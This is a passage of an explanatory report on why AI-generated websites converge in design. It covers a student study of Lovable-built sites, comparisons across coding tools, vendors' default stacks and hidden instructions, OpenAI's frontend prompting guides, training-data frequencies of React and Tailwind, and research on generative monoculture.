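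On a scale where identical pages score 100, the average pair of home pages scored 22.8. The median score between a site and its closest match in the class was much higher, at 49, and 14 of the 73 sites had a match above 70. The most similar pair, at 86, belonged to two IT consultancies whose pages shared a dark banner, gradients and a similar order of sections.

The researchers then ran a clustering algorithm, which looks for dense groups of similar pages. It put 64 of the 73 sites (88%) into six clusters. The largest contained 21 sites, including those of two IT firms, a barber and a credit-card rewards app, with an opening banner above a grid of uniform cards. A site's sector was only weakly associated with its cluster, at 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

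The count of six clusters depends on the settings. When the researchers tried 60 combinations of settings, they got between three and twelve clusters, containing 78% to 100% of the sites. The nine unclustered sites were not significantly more distinctive than the rest, so a site outside the clusters was not necessarily original.

Few of these sites fit the purple stereotype. Of the 54 sites with a vivid accent colour, 28 used warm or earthy tones and 11 used blue, and the researchers list no purple group. Half the sites used Inter for their main text, but over half used either Playfair Display or Cormorant Garamond, both serif typefaces, for headings. Many students thus avoided the best-known AI look, but their sites still resembled one another.

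### How many designs were there?

The 73 home pages had a Vendi score of 12.0, which Boussioux and colleagues describe as 73 design problems yielding roughly a dozen designs. They warn elsewhere in the paper that the score is not a literal number of designs. A score of about 12 could come from twelve groups of copies, but it could also come from 73 pages in which every pair had a similarity of about 0.27 and no page was close to a copy of another. The real pages lie between these two cases, since most pairs were not very alike but some were close.

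They also compare the 12.0 with the variety of the businesses, an effective 21.6 kinds, and conclude that the designs were only about half as varied. But the two numbers measure different things. The figure for businesses is calculated as if any two kinds were wholly different, even related trades, while the figure for designs counts partial resemblance. A similarity-based score for the businesses would be lower than 21.6, perhaps much lower.

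Comparing the opening screen with the full page is more informative. When the researchers measured only the opening screen, the Vendi score rose to 24.2 and the average similarity fell to 11.2. They note that scores for differently cropped pictures are not strictly comparable, but all their measures moved in the same direction. The sites seem to have resembled each other more further down the page than in the opening banner, which gets most of the mockery.

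The embedding is another source of uncertainty. It comes from DINOv3, an image model whose makers mostly tested it on natural photographs, and nobody has yet checked whether people see the resemblances it measures in long screenshots of web pages. A second image model's ranking of the sites by distinctiveness was only somewhat similar to DINOv3's (a correlation of 0.44).

### What the students paid attention to

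Nine students recorded themselves thinking aloud as they built their sites. They made 440 remarks judging the AI's output. Of these, 185 were about whether something worked, 154 about how it looked, and 64 about whether it suited the business. Originality came up in 15 (3.4%), although it was part of the grade. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified the remarks, and the researchers had not finished checking the classifications by hand.

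In the eight rounds of prompting with clear enough recordings, students voiced 38 intentions but typed only 27. One instruction they left out was to avoid AI-generated images. Their first prompts described the business and the desired look, while later ones mostly asked for repairs or for the page to be more "professional" or "modern". This sample is too small to generalise from, but it suggests how the open-request explanation could apply even to motivated users, who know they want something original but leave most of the design unspecified.

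The survey covered 58 of the students. On average, they rated their control over the work at 67 out of 100, their satisfaction with the AI at 6.4 out of 7 and the quality of their site at 6.1 out of 7. None of these ratings correlated detectably with how distinctive the site was (0.06 for control, 0.00 for satisfaction and 0.13 for quality), although a survey of this size could easily miss a weak relationship.

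Boussioux and colleagues infer that the students could not tell how generic their sites were because, unlike the platform, they could not see all of the sites. This is plausible, but the survey did not measure how original the students thought their sites were. Indifference probably does not explain the result, since in 78 written reflections, 48 students discussed originality or the generic look of AI designs, and many described steps they had taken to avoid that look. However, the reflections were graded, so students may have overstated their concern.

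### What the class can't show

The study has no comparison set of sites made without AI. Small businesses' promotional sites resemble each other however they are made, and many owners already use template builders. The students also shared a lecture, examples and a marking scheme, and some apparently pasted the assignment text into their prompts. The sites had similar designs even though the businesses were very different, but the study cannot show how much of that similarity came from AI. The researchers plan to add older sites by professional designers and sites from template builders, matched by type of business.

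The study also cannot separate the model's effect from the platform's. That would require giving the same briefs to the underlying model without Lovable, or to Lovable with different models.

The class is more useful as evidence of whether AI tools can produce varied designs. Everyone in the course worked with AI tools, yet the most distinctive site had an average similarity of only 4 with the others, compared with 36 for the most generic one. This suggests that the tools can produce more than one kind of page, but it is unclear how much of the originality came from the students' own editing. One of the nine students who recorded their work built by hand in an editor.

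### Five tools given the same tasks

The students mostly used one tool for different businesses. In *Design Theater*, Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues (2026) instead gave the same 24 tasks to five tools: ChatGPT, Claude, Firebase Studio, Vercel's v0 and Bolt. The tasks ranged from a local business website to a reservation system, and the tools produced 120 interfaces in total. All the tools had to use plain HTML, CSS and JavaScript, without any framework or library.

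For each task, the researchers compared the five interfaces in pairs, using three measures of distance (lower means more similar). For overall appearance, they compared embeddings from an image model made for interfaces. For layout, they had software detect the parts of each page and arrange them in a tree, then counted the changes needed to turn one tree into the other. For colour, they measured how far one page's colours would have to shift to match the other's.

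| Kind of distance | Most similar pair of tools | Least similar pair | Average of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Claude and v0: 0.119 | ChatGPT and Firebase: 0.151 | 0.137 |
| Layout | Bolt and Claude: 0.181 | Claude and ChatGPT: 0.211 | 0.196 |
| Colour | Claude and v0: 20.6 | Bolt and ChatGPT: 39.7 | not given |

Imteyaz and colleagues conclude that the tools converge in appearance and layout but vary more in colour. The figures support this only weakly, because the colour distances are on a different scale and 20.6 can't be compared with 0.119. The spread across pairs of tools can be compared. The least similar pair was further apart than the most similar pair by 27% in appearance, 17% in layout and 93% in colour, so the choice of tools to compare matters a lot for colour but little for appearance or layout.

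However, a narrow spread does not show that the designs are close, because five human designers who were all equally different from one another would also produce one. The researchers acknowledge that they have no human reference set. The benchmark by Rusia and colleagues is better evidence about similarity across models because it included human designs.

The ban on libraries rules out shadcn/ui as the direct cause of any similarity, but it may also have made the pages more alike by limiting the tools' options. Each tool ran with its usual hidden instructions, so this study doesn't separate the model's effect from the product's either.

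### Websites were converging before AI

Even if a study included human-made websites as a baseline, that baseline would change over time. Goree and colleagues (2021) used computer vision to compare representative websites from 2003 to 2019 and interviewed designers about the trend toward similar designs. According to Imteyaz and colleagues, sites grew more alike after 2007, and the distance between layouts fell by over 30%.

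Goree and colleagues linked this sameness partly to shared libraries and frameworks, such as Bootstrap. According to Boussioux and colleagues, the study also linked it to standard designs for mobile phones. A page that must fit a narrow screen has fewer possible arrangements, and a single stack of cards works on almost any device. Neither cause involves a language model, so some of the sameness in AI-made sites probably comes from the websites the models learned from.

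The right baseline also depends on the claim. Professional work is the right comparison for the claim that AI sites are less varied than what professional designers make. The claim that AI has made small-business websites less varied requires a comparison with what those businesses would otherwise have had, often a site from a template builder or no site at all. AI might do badly in the first comparison and reasonably well in the second.

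### In defence of familiar designs

Some sameness is useful. A visitor who wants to know when a bakery closes will look for a menu at the top of the page and contact details at the bottom, and an unusual layout makes them harder to find. The people who saw the students' sites cared about finding information easily. One coffee-house owner wanted the opening hours and address moved to the top because the staff spent so much time answering questions about them by phone. In 65 detailed accounts of feedback, Boussioux and colleagues found no owner or customer who asked for a site to look less like other websites.

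People may also like typical designs. Boussioux and colleagues cite research by Landwehr and colleagues, who found that people liked more typical car designs better when they first saw them, and that these designs sold better. If the same is true of websites, a business that depends on first-time visitors has a good reason to choose a conventional page.

The usability argument supports similar layouts better than similar styling. Visitors benefit from finding the menu in the usual place, but they gain nothing from every bakery using the same serif headings and earthy colours. Some features on Krebs's list make pages harder to use, such as grey text that barely meets the recommended contrast against a dark background.

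The argument that people like typical designs also has limits. In the car research, a typical design is one close to the average for its category, so a bakery page would benefit from looking like other bakery pages. That does not justify giving a barber and an IT firm the same grid of cards. Landwehr and colleagues also found that people come to prefer unusual designs after seeing them repeatedly, and a bakery's regular customers may see its page every week. But the student who approves the design, the owner who checks it and the customer who tests it all judge it after a few looks at most.

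## What coding products decide before the model answers

Most of the students in the University of Washington course used Lovable, which was set up to use React before any of them typed a prompt. A product like Lovable gives all its customers the same scaffolding around the model: hidden instructions, starter templates and a restricted environment for running the code.

### One request inside Lovable

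Lovable starts each new project from a template. According to Lovable's *Upgrade to TanStack Start*, the default since 13 May 2026 has been TanStack Start, a framework built on React (Enterprise customers followed on 22 June). So if a bakery owner asks Lovable for a landing page, the project includes React before the model reads the request.

The hidden instructions also steer the model toward a particular framework. In *Building apps using TanStack Start*, Hedin (2026) writes that Lovable, Hedin's employer, adds TanStack rules to every request in these projects. TanStack Start came out after most models' training data ended, so without the rules a model would fall back on code for Next.js, an older React framework, or on outdated versions of TanStack. Lovable based the rules on instructions that TanStack's team maintains for AI tools. The rules also cover how an app looks, but Hedin does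 not quote them, so it is unclear how much of the bakery's design they determine.

The model then writes the page as React components. It can still choose the wording, section order, pictures and colours, as far as the rules allow. Finally, Lovable builds the project and shows the owner a preview. The build is set up for a TanStack project, so a page written in Svelte would need a different build before the owner could see it.

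Lovable can convert the page to static HTML when the owner publishes it, because every visitor sees the same content. A simple bakery page could reach visitors in much the same form if the model had written plain HTML. React mainly matters to whoever edits the code later, which in Lovable is usually the model.

It is less clear when Lovable decides the styling. Lovable's *Tech Stack & Exports*, an undated help page that describes the stack used before May 2026, lists Tailwind and shadcn/ui alongside React. Under that stack, the bakery owner got the framework, styling system and component library together. Hedin compares the old and new stacks layer by layer but does not mention styling. When Lovable upgrades an older project, it keeps the theme and styling, so the new stack probably still includes Tailwind.

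That upgrade also shows that the framework does not determine a site's look. Lovable rewrites the page structure for TanStack Start but keeps the design.

Some of these choices are defaults. Customers on the older stack could ask for Next.js, and Lovable said it might be able to adapt. Other choices are closer to limits. Lovable does not produce WordPress sites, and it advises anyone who needs one to export the code and rebuild the main sections by hand. The difference hardly matters to the bakery owner, who has never heard of Next.js and so won't ask for it.

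### Other products and what they tell the user

The evidence on the other products comes from outside the companies and is less specific. Web Directions, which trains web professionals, reports that v0 defaults to React. In *dead framework theory*, an undated AI Focus essay, Paul Kinlan writes that Replit and Bolt put React into their hidden instructions, but he does not quote them. Shin and colleagues' walkthrough covered Lovable, v0, Replit, Claude's artifacts, and the canvases in ChatGPT and Gemini (artifacts and canvases are panels where a chat assistant shows a working page). They did not say which of the six default to React and which to plain web code. None of these sources identifies the styling system or component library that a particular product supplies.

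Such a default can be easy to override. Imteyaz and colleagues required v0, Bolt and other tools to use plain HTML, CSS and JavaScript, and still got an interface for every task.

The walkthrough is more useful for showing when users learn of the choices. One of the researchers spent a week building websites with the six tools. ChatGPT's canvas and v0 produced the page first and described it afterwards. Gemini and Claude gave a one-line plan beforehand, and Lovable and Replit gave a longer one. Even when a tool showed its plan first, the user had little chance to change it before the page appeared. Shin and colleagues argue that a team that adopts a framework such as Bootstrap at least knows it has done so, while people who describe a site in ordinary words tend to believe the tool is limitlessly flexible.

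Shin and colleagues illustrate the risk with a landing page for a Japanese retail chain. The models produced a minimalist layout and justified it as a Japanese preference, but earlier research cited by Shin and colleagues found that Japanese web design tends to be dense with information. The chain being Japanese could have changed the design, but the models' explanation gave it as a reason for what looks like their usual one. This is a single example, and minimalism is a real tradition in Japanese retail (Muji is the best-known case), so the layout might suit some chains. But the explanation would mislead a user who did not know that most Japanese sites look different.

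A question about the chain's customers might have prevented this, but a product's developers can instruct the model not to ask. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide*, from August 2025, includes sample instructions for developers who want the model to work more independently. These tell it to pick the most reasonable assumption and proceed without asking the user to confirm it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says GPT-6 Astra is more inclined to ask than earlier models and provides wording to make it ask less.

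So the open-request and product-constraint explanations overlap, because when the owner leaves the design open, the product may have told the model to choose one on its own.

### What OpenAI recommends

OpenAI also advises developers on which tools to use with its models. In the GPT-5 guide, it said it was confident the model could handle any web framework, but it recommended a short list for new apps: Next.js, React or HTML, with Tailwind, shadcn/ui and Radix Themes for styling and components. Inter was among the recommended fonts. OpenAI's *Frontend with GPT-5* repeats the list and adds that it is not exhaustive.

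The GPT-5 guide also offers sample rules that developers can put in an agent's instructions. The rules set Next.js, Tailwind and shadcn/ui as the defaults, along with an icon set and a state-management library. They also give `zinc`, one of Tailwind's greys, as an example of a neutral base colour. OpenAI invited developers to change the rules to suit their taste, but a company that used them unchanged would have given all its customers the same stack and probably the same grey.

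By March 2026, OpenAI was advising developers to avoid much of the familiar look while still recommending the same tools. OpenAI's *Designing delightful frontends with GPT-5.4* suggests starting most web projects with React and Tailwind. Its sample prompt tells the model to avoid Inter and purple-on-white colour schemes, and to leave out cards unless the user interacts with them.

The later guides no longer recommend a stack. OpenAI's *Frontend prompt instructions*, written for GPT-5.5, name an icon set and a library for 3D graphics but no framework or styling system. They warn against pages dominated by purple gradients and against cream, sand and espresso palettes, so OpenAI had evidently noticed newer clichés too. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* refers developers to those instructions. Neither OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, which promises better layout and visual hierarchy, nor the GPT-6 guide names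 a web framework. The models may still choose React so often that OpenAI sees no need to recommend it.

OpenAI says that it trained GPT-5 to have good "baseline aesthetic taste" and GPT-5.4 with a focus on interfaces and the use of images. It adds that GPT-5.4 "performs particularly strongly" with React and Tailwind, but it doesn't say in these guides that it trained a model specifically for either tool. The strong performance could come from deliberate tuning or just from seeing a lot of React and Tailwind code in training. OpenAI says that models given vague prompts often fall back on patterns that are frequent in the training data, though it gives no measurements.

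### Why a vendor wants one stack

A company that supports a single stack only has to get one kind of project to build, preview and publish reliably. Hedin gives further reasons for choosing TanStack Start. Its type system, which checks that each piece of code receives the kind of data it expects, catches some of the model's mistakes before a user sees them. Code that runs on the server can sit beside the component that uses it, so fewer separate parts can fail. File names and markers show where each piece of code runs, which helps the model edit it later.

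A shared structure also makes repairs easier to automate. When Lovable upgrades an older project, it lists the pages, converts them, builds the result and loads every page to check that it works. A company that supported ten frameworks would need ten versions of that procedure.

Web Directions is more sceptical. It argues that the tools' preference for React is ironic, because a model can write HTML, CSS and JavaScript directly and doesn't need a framework to manage complexity as people do. But it also reports an objection from the article's reviewers that coding agents can struggle when given the whole range of browser features. A framework narrows that range, though other constraints might do the same.

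These are good reasons to have one stack, but they don't explain why it should be React. Hedin lists staying in the React ecosystem among the requirements for the new framework, so Lovable considered only React frameworks and did not compare React with Vue and Svelte on these grounds. Linsley (2026) gives the same account from TanStack's side in *TanStack + Lovable Partnership*.

The engineering reasons do even less to justify similar designs. A reliable preview may depend on a known framework, but it does not require the same grey or grid of cards.

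### Kinlan's two loops

Kinlan argues that coding tools default to React for commercial reasons. Tool makers need to give developers code they can maintain, and for most web developers that now means React. A tool that defaulted to something else would lose customers to its rivals.

In Kinlan's view, this creates two loops that reinforce each other. One is the training-data loop that Twist and colleagues also warn about. In the other, toolmakers instruct their models to use React because developers know it, and the resulting sites increase demand for tools that produce React. This second loop would continue even if models had no default bias toward React. A new framework would have to become part of both loops, and Kinlan estimates that getting into the training data alone takes at least 12 to 18 months. Kinlan concludes that displacing React has become "functionally impossible".

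The evidence for the loops is mostly circumstantial. Kinlan cites figures from BuiltWith, which tracks the technologies that websites use, showing more than 13 million new React sites outside the top million in a year. Use of AI coding tools grew rapidly over the same period, though Kinlan acknowledges that this is only a correlation. Kinlan also cites HTTP Archive data showing that React use stalled at about 1.2 million sites. BuiltWith covers some 414 million domains, many of which may be parked or unused, while HTTP Archive covers 12 to 16 million sites that people visit. If both sources are right, much of React's growth has been on sites with few visitors. A surge of AI-made projects could explain that, but so could other abandoned or experimental sites.

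The people who rely most on defaults also have the least need for maintainable code. Kinlan observes that users of tools like Lovable may never look at the code. Some will eventually hire a developer, which gives Lovable a reason to prefer a well-known framework, but a bakery owner who only edits the page by chatting benefits little from that choice.

Lovable's switch to TanStack Start in May 2026 shows that hidden instructions can bypass the first loop. Kinlan wrote that a framework missing from the training data effectively doesn't exist until a later round of training, though his advice to seek a place in hidden instructions implies that they offer a way around this. TanStack Start was missing from most models' data, but it became the default in one of the most popular tools as soon as Lovable supplied a template and a set of rules. The second loop still applied, because Lovable would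 consider only frameworks that used React.

Kinlan also speculated that framework makers might one day pay tool companies for a place in their instructions. In this case, the tool company is supporting the framework maker. Linsley announced in July 2026 that Lovable had become a partner of TanStack and was supporting the open-source tools Lovable depends on.

### The same model with and without its scaffolding

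A template or published instruction can show that a product imposed a choice, but not what the model would have chosen on its own. If Lovable removed its template, the model might still use React for most sites. In that case, the template only makes a common choice universal.

For a front-end product, Hedin's account of the TanStack rules comes closest to comparing a model with and without its scaffolding. Hedin reports that generated code follows the new patterns much more accurately with the rules, but gives no figures. Without them, a model asked for TanStack code slips into writing Next.js. Both are React frameworks, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model would have chosen React for an empty project.

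In a sample of OpenAI's internal tests of coding agents using GPT-5.6, shorter system prompts (the standing instructions that a product gives its model) raised scores by roughly 10% to 15% and cut the number of tokens by 41% to 66%. Some products may be giving their models more instructions than they need. OpenAI did not report whether the agents also chose different tools or produced more varied work.

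OpenAI's examples for GPT-5 give a small hint about how the bare model behaves. The code sends the model a one-line request for a retro-games shop's landing page, with no hidden instructions or starter project. The request doesn't mention HTML or any framework. GPT-5 answered with a page that OpenAI saved as a single HTML file and opened in a browser without a build step. Requests for the same shop's page in pastel colours and for a snake game also produced single files.

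These few demonstrations suggest that GPT-5 doesn't always produce a React project with a build step when someone asks for a website. At least for simple pages, the coding products may be adding that setup. But OpenAI chose which demonstrations to publish, and a single HTML file can still load React or Tailwind from elsewhere on the web.

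## How much the training data explains

When neither the product nor an existing project determines which tools to use, a model's choice comes mainly from its training. If live websites are a fair guide to the training data, models don't simply repeat what that data contains most often, because they favor React and few live websites use it.

### React is rare on websites and common among developers

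Most websites use jQuery, a JavaScript library from 2006 that makes it easier to change a page after it has loaded. In September 2026, 66.4% of websites used it, compared with 6.1% for React, 0.6% for Vue and 0.1% for Svelte, according to W3Techs' *Usage statistics and market shares of JavaScript libraries* (2026). jQuery is even more common on older pages, which make up much of any large crawl. Its share was 78.5% in January 2022, according to W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of javascript libraries for websites* (2026).

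The gap in styling is just as wide. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of css frameworks for websites* (2026) reports that 14.1% of websites used Bootstrap in June and 0.3% used Tailwind.

A model that copied these proportions would build the bakery page with jQuery, and might well build it as a theme for WordPress, the publishing system used by 40.7% of websites according to W3Techs' *Usage statistics and market shares of content management systems*.

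But the number of websites using a library is a poor measure of how much code is written with it. HTTP Archive's *2024 Web Almanac*, which found jQuery on 74% of pages and React on 10%, attributes a significant part of jQuery's share to WordPress. A thousand bakery websites can use one WordPress theme, with its source code in a single repository, and their owners need not write any code. HTTP Archive's *CMS* cites estimates that around 60% of WordPress sites use a page builder, a visual tool for laying out pages. A React application more often has its own source code, because its developers wrote components for it.

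React does much better in surveys, which count the people who write code. InfoQ (2026) reports the results of the State of JavaScript 2025 survey, and Pagepro's *Stack Overflow 2025* covers a survey of programmers in general. JetBrains surveyed developers who use Django, a Python framework for servers.

| Group | jQuery | React | Next.js |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites, September 2026 | 66.4% | 6.1% | 3.3% |
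| Web pages, 2024 | 74% | 10% | not given |
| Django developers, 2026 | 23% | 38% | 15%, including Nuxt |
| Programmers in general, 2025 | not given | 44% | 20% |
| JavaScript developers, 2025 | not given | 83.6% | 59% |

The share of developers who use React is more than twice as high in the JavaScript survey as in the Django survey, so estimates of what developers use depend on which developers are surveyed. Django developers also split fairly evenly between Bootstrap (45%) and Tailwind (39%).

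Package download counts are also biased. WordPress comes with its own copy of jQuery, so WordPress sites don't add to jQuery's downloads from npm, the JavaScript package registry. An automated build of a React project can download React again each time it runs. Public repositories have also moved towards TypeScript, which Next.js uses by default for new projects. According to GitHub's 2025 *Octoverse* report, TypeScript passed Python and JavaScript in August 2025 to become the language with the most contributors.

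### Frequency given the request

Because a model predicts each token from the text before it, what matters is how often React follows a request like the user's, which can differ greatly from how often React appears overall. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(React | request) ∝ P(React) × P(request | React)

The left side is the probability of React given the request. The right side multiplies React's overall frequency by the chance that a React example comes with a request of this kind. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a collection holds 700 jQuery examples and 100 React examples. Phrases like "modern web app" accompany 2% of the jQuery examples and 40% of the React ones, so 14 jQuery examples and 40 React examples fit the request. React makes up 74% of these matches, although the collection has seven times as many jQuery examples.

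Words such as "app" and "dashboard" probably make React more likely in this way, and so does the style of a recent tutorial, with a short request followed by a complete file. A request to repair the picture slider on an old WordPress site would make jQuery more likely. Models do respond to such subtle cues. When Twist and colleagues gave Claude models descriptions taken from Java programs, the models answered in Java. The same reasoning could explain why models pick newer tools more often than older ones.

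In this form, though, the theory is hard to refute. Whatever a model chooses, someone can describe the request in a way that makes that choice common among similar training examples. To test the theory, a researcher would have to decide which training examples resemble the request and count the tools they use before looking at the model's answers.

Even an accurate count of the tools used in comparable projects may explain only which tool a model picks most often, not why it picks that tool almost every time. If 60% of those projects use a tool, a model that matches its training data will use it in about 60% of its answers. Claude Fable 5 picked Mantine in all ten identifiable answers for a plain React project, and it is unlikely that nearly all such projects use Mantine.

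### What goes into a code corpus

Companies rarely publish the training data of their leading models, so most of what is publicly known about such data comes from open projects. The best-known open collection is probably The Stack, which Kocetkov, Li and colleagues described in 2022. Its first version held 3.1 terabytes of code in 30 languages, taken from GitHub repositories whose licences allow reuse. Developers who train a model on such a collection make several choices that can change how often a tool appears in training.

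Removing near-duplicate files from the training data improved the performance of models trained on The Stack. This matters particularly for shadcn/ui, which copies each component's source code into the developer's project. Thousands of repositories therefore contain almost the same button file, and a filter for near-duplicates would discard most of them. It would keep the pages that import the button, because they all differ. The remaining data would contain many examples of the button in use but few of its source code.

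Selecting code by popularity is less common than one might expect. In *SantaCoder* (2023), Ben Allal, Li and colleagues trained small models only on files from repositories with at least five GitHub stars, and the filter made the models significantly worse. Other filters select for teaching value. For *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft had GPT-4 rate code samples by how useful they would be to a student, then trained a classifier on the ratings to filter the rest. Such a filter favours tidy, explained examples. Applied to web pages, it might favour tutorials over the code of working businesses, though the project concerned Python.

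The same project added about a billion tokens of textbooks and exercises that GPT-3.5 had written. Gunasekar and colleagues warned that a model asked for such material tends to repeat the same concepts and solutions, so they varied the topics and intended readers. Synthetic examples can thus pass an older model's habits directly to a newer one, even if no one publishes a website the older model made. None of these projects reported how the filters or the synthetic examples changed the mix of front-end tools.

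### The indigo button

The best-known story about a design default concerns the colour indigo. Tailwind's makers sell Tailwind UI, a collection of ready-made page parts. Adam Wathan, who created Tailwind, publicly apologised for "making every button in Tailwind UI `bg-indigo-500`" five years earlier and so turning AI-made interfaces indigo. GradientsHub's *AI Color Trend* reproduces the post, and West's *Why Every AI-Built Website Looks the Same (Blame Tailwind's Indigo-500)* dates it to August 2025.

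According to GradientsHub, tutorial writers used the indigo in their examples, open-source projects adopted it for buttons and cards, and AI companies collected all of this as training data. Wathan has added, according to HTTP Archive, that Tailwind's documentation used deep purples in the early 2020s, when the major training crawls probably took place, and that the models kept using them after designers had moved on.

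Retellings tend to exaggerate the story. YouWare's *How We Escaped the Purple Prison of AI Frontends* says Wathan made indigo the default interface colour, but his post was about demonstration components. Tailwind doesn't colour a button until the developer adds a class.

The Tailwind explanation fits how a model learns. With Tailwind, the colour's name is part of the button's markup. After writing `bg-`, the model is likely to continue with indigo if indigo often came next in similar buttons in its training data. In an ordinary stylesheet, the same colour would appear as `#6366f1`, often in a different file from the button, which makes the association harder to learn.

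This account is plausible, but nobody quoted in it has measured the cause. Wathan knows what colour the buttons were, but not what AI companies collected, and GradientsHub gives no counts. Someone could start measuring it by searching an open code collection for `bg-indigo-500` and its blue and green equivalents, since the class name is a fixed piece of text. Finished sites support the account modestly at best, since Krebs found few with indigo accents and HTTP Archive found no surge of the colour among Tailwind sites. The account also doesn't explain the cream and espresso palettes that OpenAI has more recently told developers to avoid.

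### The lighthouse study

*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) applies this kind of counting to short stories. It covers 20,000 stories by four small models available in April 2026, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. Each model wrote 1,000 stories for each of five differently worded prompts, which asked for a story and gave no further instructions.

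Another model then extracted the characters' first names, their professions and the settings. Hamilton and Mimno ranked these words by frequency and used a statistical method to find where the frequencies dropped off. That left 11 core words, and 88.3% of the stories contained at least one. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of stories and a character called Elias in 26.5%. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

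To find the source, they compared how often the words appear in other collections. They used 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021 and the public training data of OLMo 3, the Allen Institute's model family. A classifier separated fiction from other text. The table gives occurrences per million words.

| Word | Generated stories | Published novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Fiction in later training data |
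|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |

The models' rates are far higher than those in the novels or the pretraining data. The names are much more common in the later training data, but still far rarer than in the models' output. "Lighthouse" is only about twice as common in the later training data as in pretraining fiction. About 3,050 of the 78,958 stories in OLMo 3's later training data contain a core word. Many of the other stories are fan fiction, and some are adult or crude.

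The core words become more common with each stage of later training. They appear in 3.0% of stories in supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates sample answers, 8.0% in the stage where it learns from pairs of accepted and rejected answers, and 10.9% in reinforcement learning. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that a small amount of data can have a disproportionate effect when used with a powerful tuning method. They speculate, but did not test, that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, leaving mild, generic stories.

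Their counts convincingly rule out the overall frequency of lighthouses in the training stories as the explanation, but they are weaker evidence against frequency among stories written for similar requests. The models received only "write a story", while many of the training stories were probably answers to detailed requests about particular characters. If lighthouses are common in the few answers to bare requests, the models may be reproducing a pattern in their training data. Hamilton and Mimno saw similar behaviour with more complex prompts, which is evidence against this explanation, but they give no figures.

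They also counted only the accepted answer in each pair. Tuning on pairs raises the probability of whatever distinguishes accepted answers from rejected ones. If the rejected stories mention Elias just as often, this tuning should not make the name more likely. Counting the name in both accepted and rejected answers would settle whether it did.

A similar study of front-end code would need a model with public training data and thousands of pages that the model made from short requests. The researchers would list the recurring features and count them in human-made sites, in pretraining code and at each stage of tuning. Features such as `bg-indigo-500`, the font Inter or a line that imports a shadcn/ui button are as easy to search for as a name. A row of three equal cards is harder to find because developers can write it in many ways, so the researchers would have to render the training examples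 and inspect the layout. They would also need to match examples to the request and count rejected answers as well as accepted ones.

To test whether the training data causes a model to produce indigo buttons, and isn't just correlated with them, researchers could change every indigo button in the tuning data to green, retrain the model and check whether it produces green buttons. They could repeat this separately with the pretraining data to learn which stage matters more. Swapping the colour is a cleaner test than deleting the examples because it leaves the amount and quality of the code unchanged.

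### Answers narrower than their source

Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, introduced the term "generative monoculture" for model output that varies less than the human-made data for the same task. They test for it by choosing a feature of the answers and comparing its spread in the source data with its spread in the model's answers. In book reviews, for example, GPT-4's average score on a scale of positivity was above 0.95 for every book, while the average for human reviews was that high for only 2.8% of the books.

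Their code experiments used 100 easy problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. For each problem, they took 20 correct Python solutions by people and at least 20 each by GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. They measured the overlap in algorithms with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across the two sets. If one solution uses sorting and a greedy search and another uses sorting and a binary search, they share one algorithm of three and score 1/3.

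For most problems, the models' solutions overlapped heavily in their algorithms, more than the human ones did. A plagiarism detector gave the human solutions a score of zero on every problem and found very high similarity among the models' solutions. The models' code was also more than twice as likely to be correct as the human submissions, ran faster, and used less memory. Some of the lost variety therefore consisted of slow solutions of little value.

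The comparison sets one model against many people, as the benchmark by Rusia and colleagues does, and a single programmer might also repeat a method. Wu and colleagues also had to assume that the contest solutions were in the models' training data. The models are now old, and a contest problem has a correct answer, unlike a bakery page. Still, the result fits the problem with conditional frequency. The people and the models were given the same tasks, so different requests can't explain the narrowing.

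### Generated code in later training data

Twist et al. and Kinlan describe a loop in which AI-written code helps train the next models. This loop strengthens a default only if the models' output is less varied than their training data. Suppose 60% of human-made projects in a collection use Tailwind, and a fifth of the next collection is AI-generated. If the model also uses Tailwind in 60% of its projects, the share in the next collection stays at 60% on average. If the model uses it in 90%, the share rises to 66%.

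Researchers have measured parts of this loop separately. Respondents to State of JS (2025) estimated that AI produced 29% of their code, up from 20% a year earlier. W3Techs lists v0 as the system behind 0.1% of websites. ForkLog describes a study of archived websites in which AI-written pages were 33% more similar to each other than human-written ones, though the study compared the pages' text, not their design.

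When Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained successive models on text generated by the previous one, rare material disappeared first. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) showed that this collapse can be avoided if developers add generated data to the original human data instead of replacing it, which is closer to how the web grows. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) combines research on synthetic training data with evidence that AI makes its users' work more alike to suggest a feedback loop.

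There is no measurement of how much AI-generated front-end code enters the training data of new models, or how much of it remains after filtering. A bakery page made with Lovable may never appear in a public repository, and a filter for near-copies would remove some of the most repetitive code. Companies may also discard generated pages that look generic, or deliberately add synthetic ones.

Changes in how people use the tools are consistent with the loop but don't confirm it. Willison (2026) quotes Wathan as saying that Tailwind is growing faster than ever, while traffic to its documentation is down about 40% from early 2023. Agents may be adding Tailwind to projects for people who never read about it, or developers may still be choosing Tailwind themselves but putting their questions to a chatbot. Pagepro reports that React use rose from 39% to 44% of programmers in a year, while its "admired"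 score, the share of users who want to keep using it (Stack Overflow, 2025), fell from 62% to 52%. AI defaults could spread a tool that its users like less, but so could employers with large React code bases to maintain.

The loop should also make established defaults stronger, but Fable 5 switched from shadcn/ui to Mantine in the plain React project even as AI-written code was becoming more common.

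## The mathematics of how training magnifies a common choice

Suppose a pretrained model matches its data and, for a bakery page, assigns a 60% probability to React and 40% to plain HTML. Something else must amplify this preference for the model to pick React nearly every time.

### Low temperature

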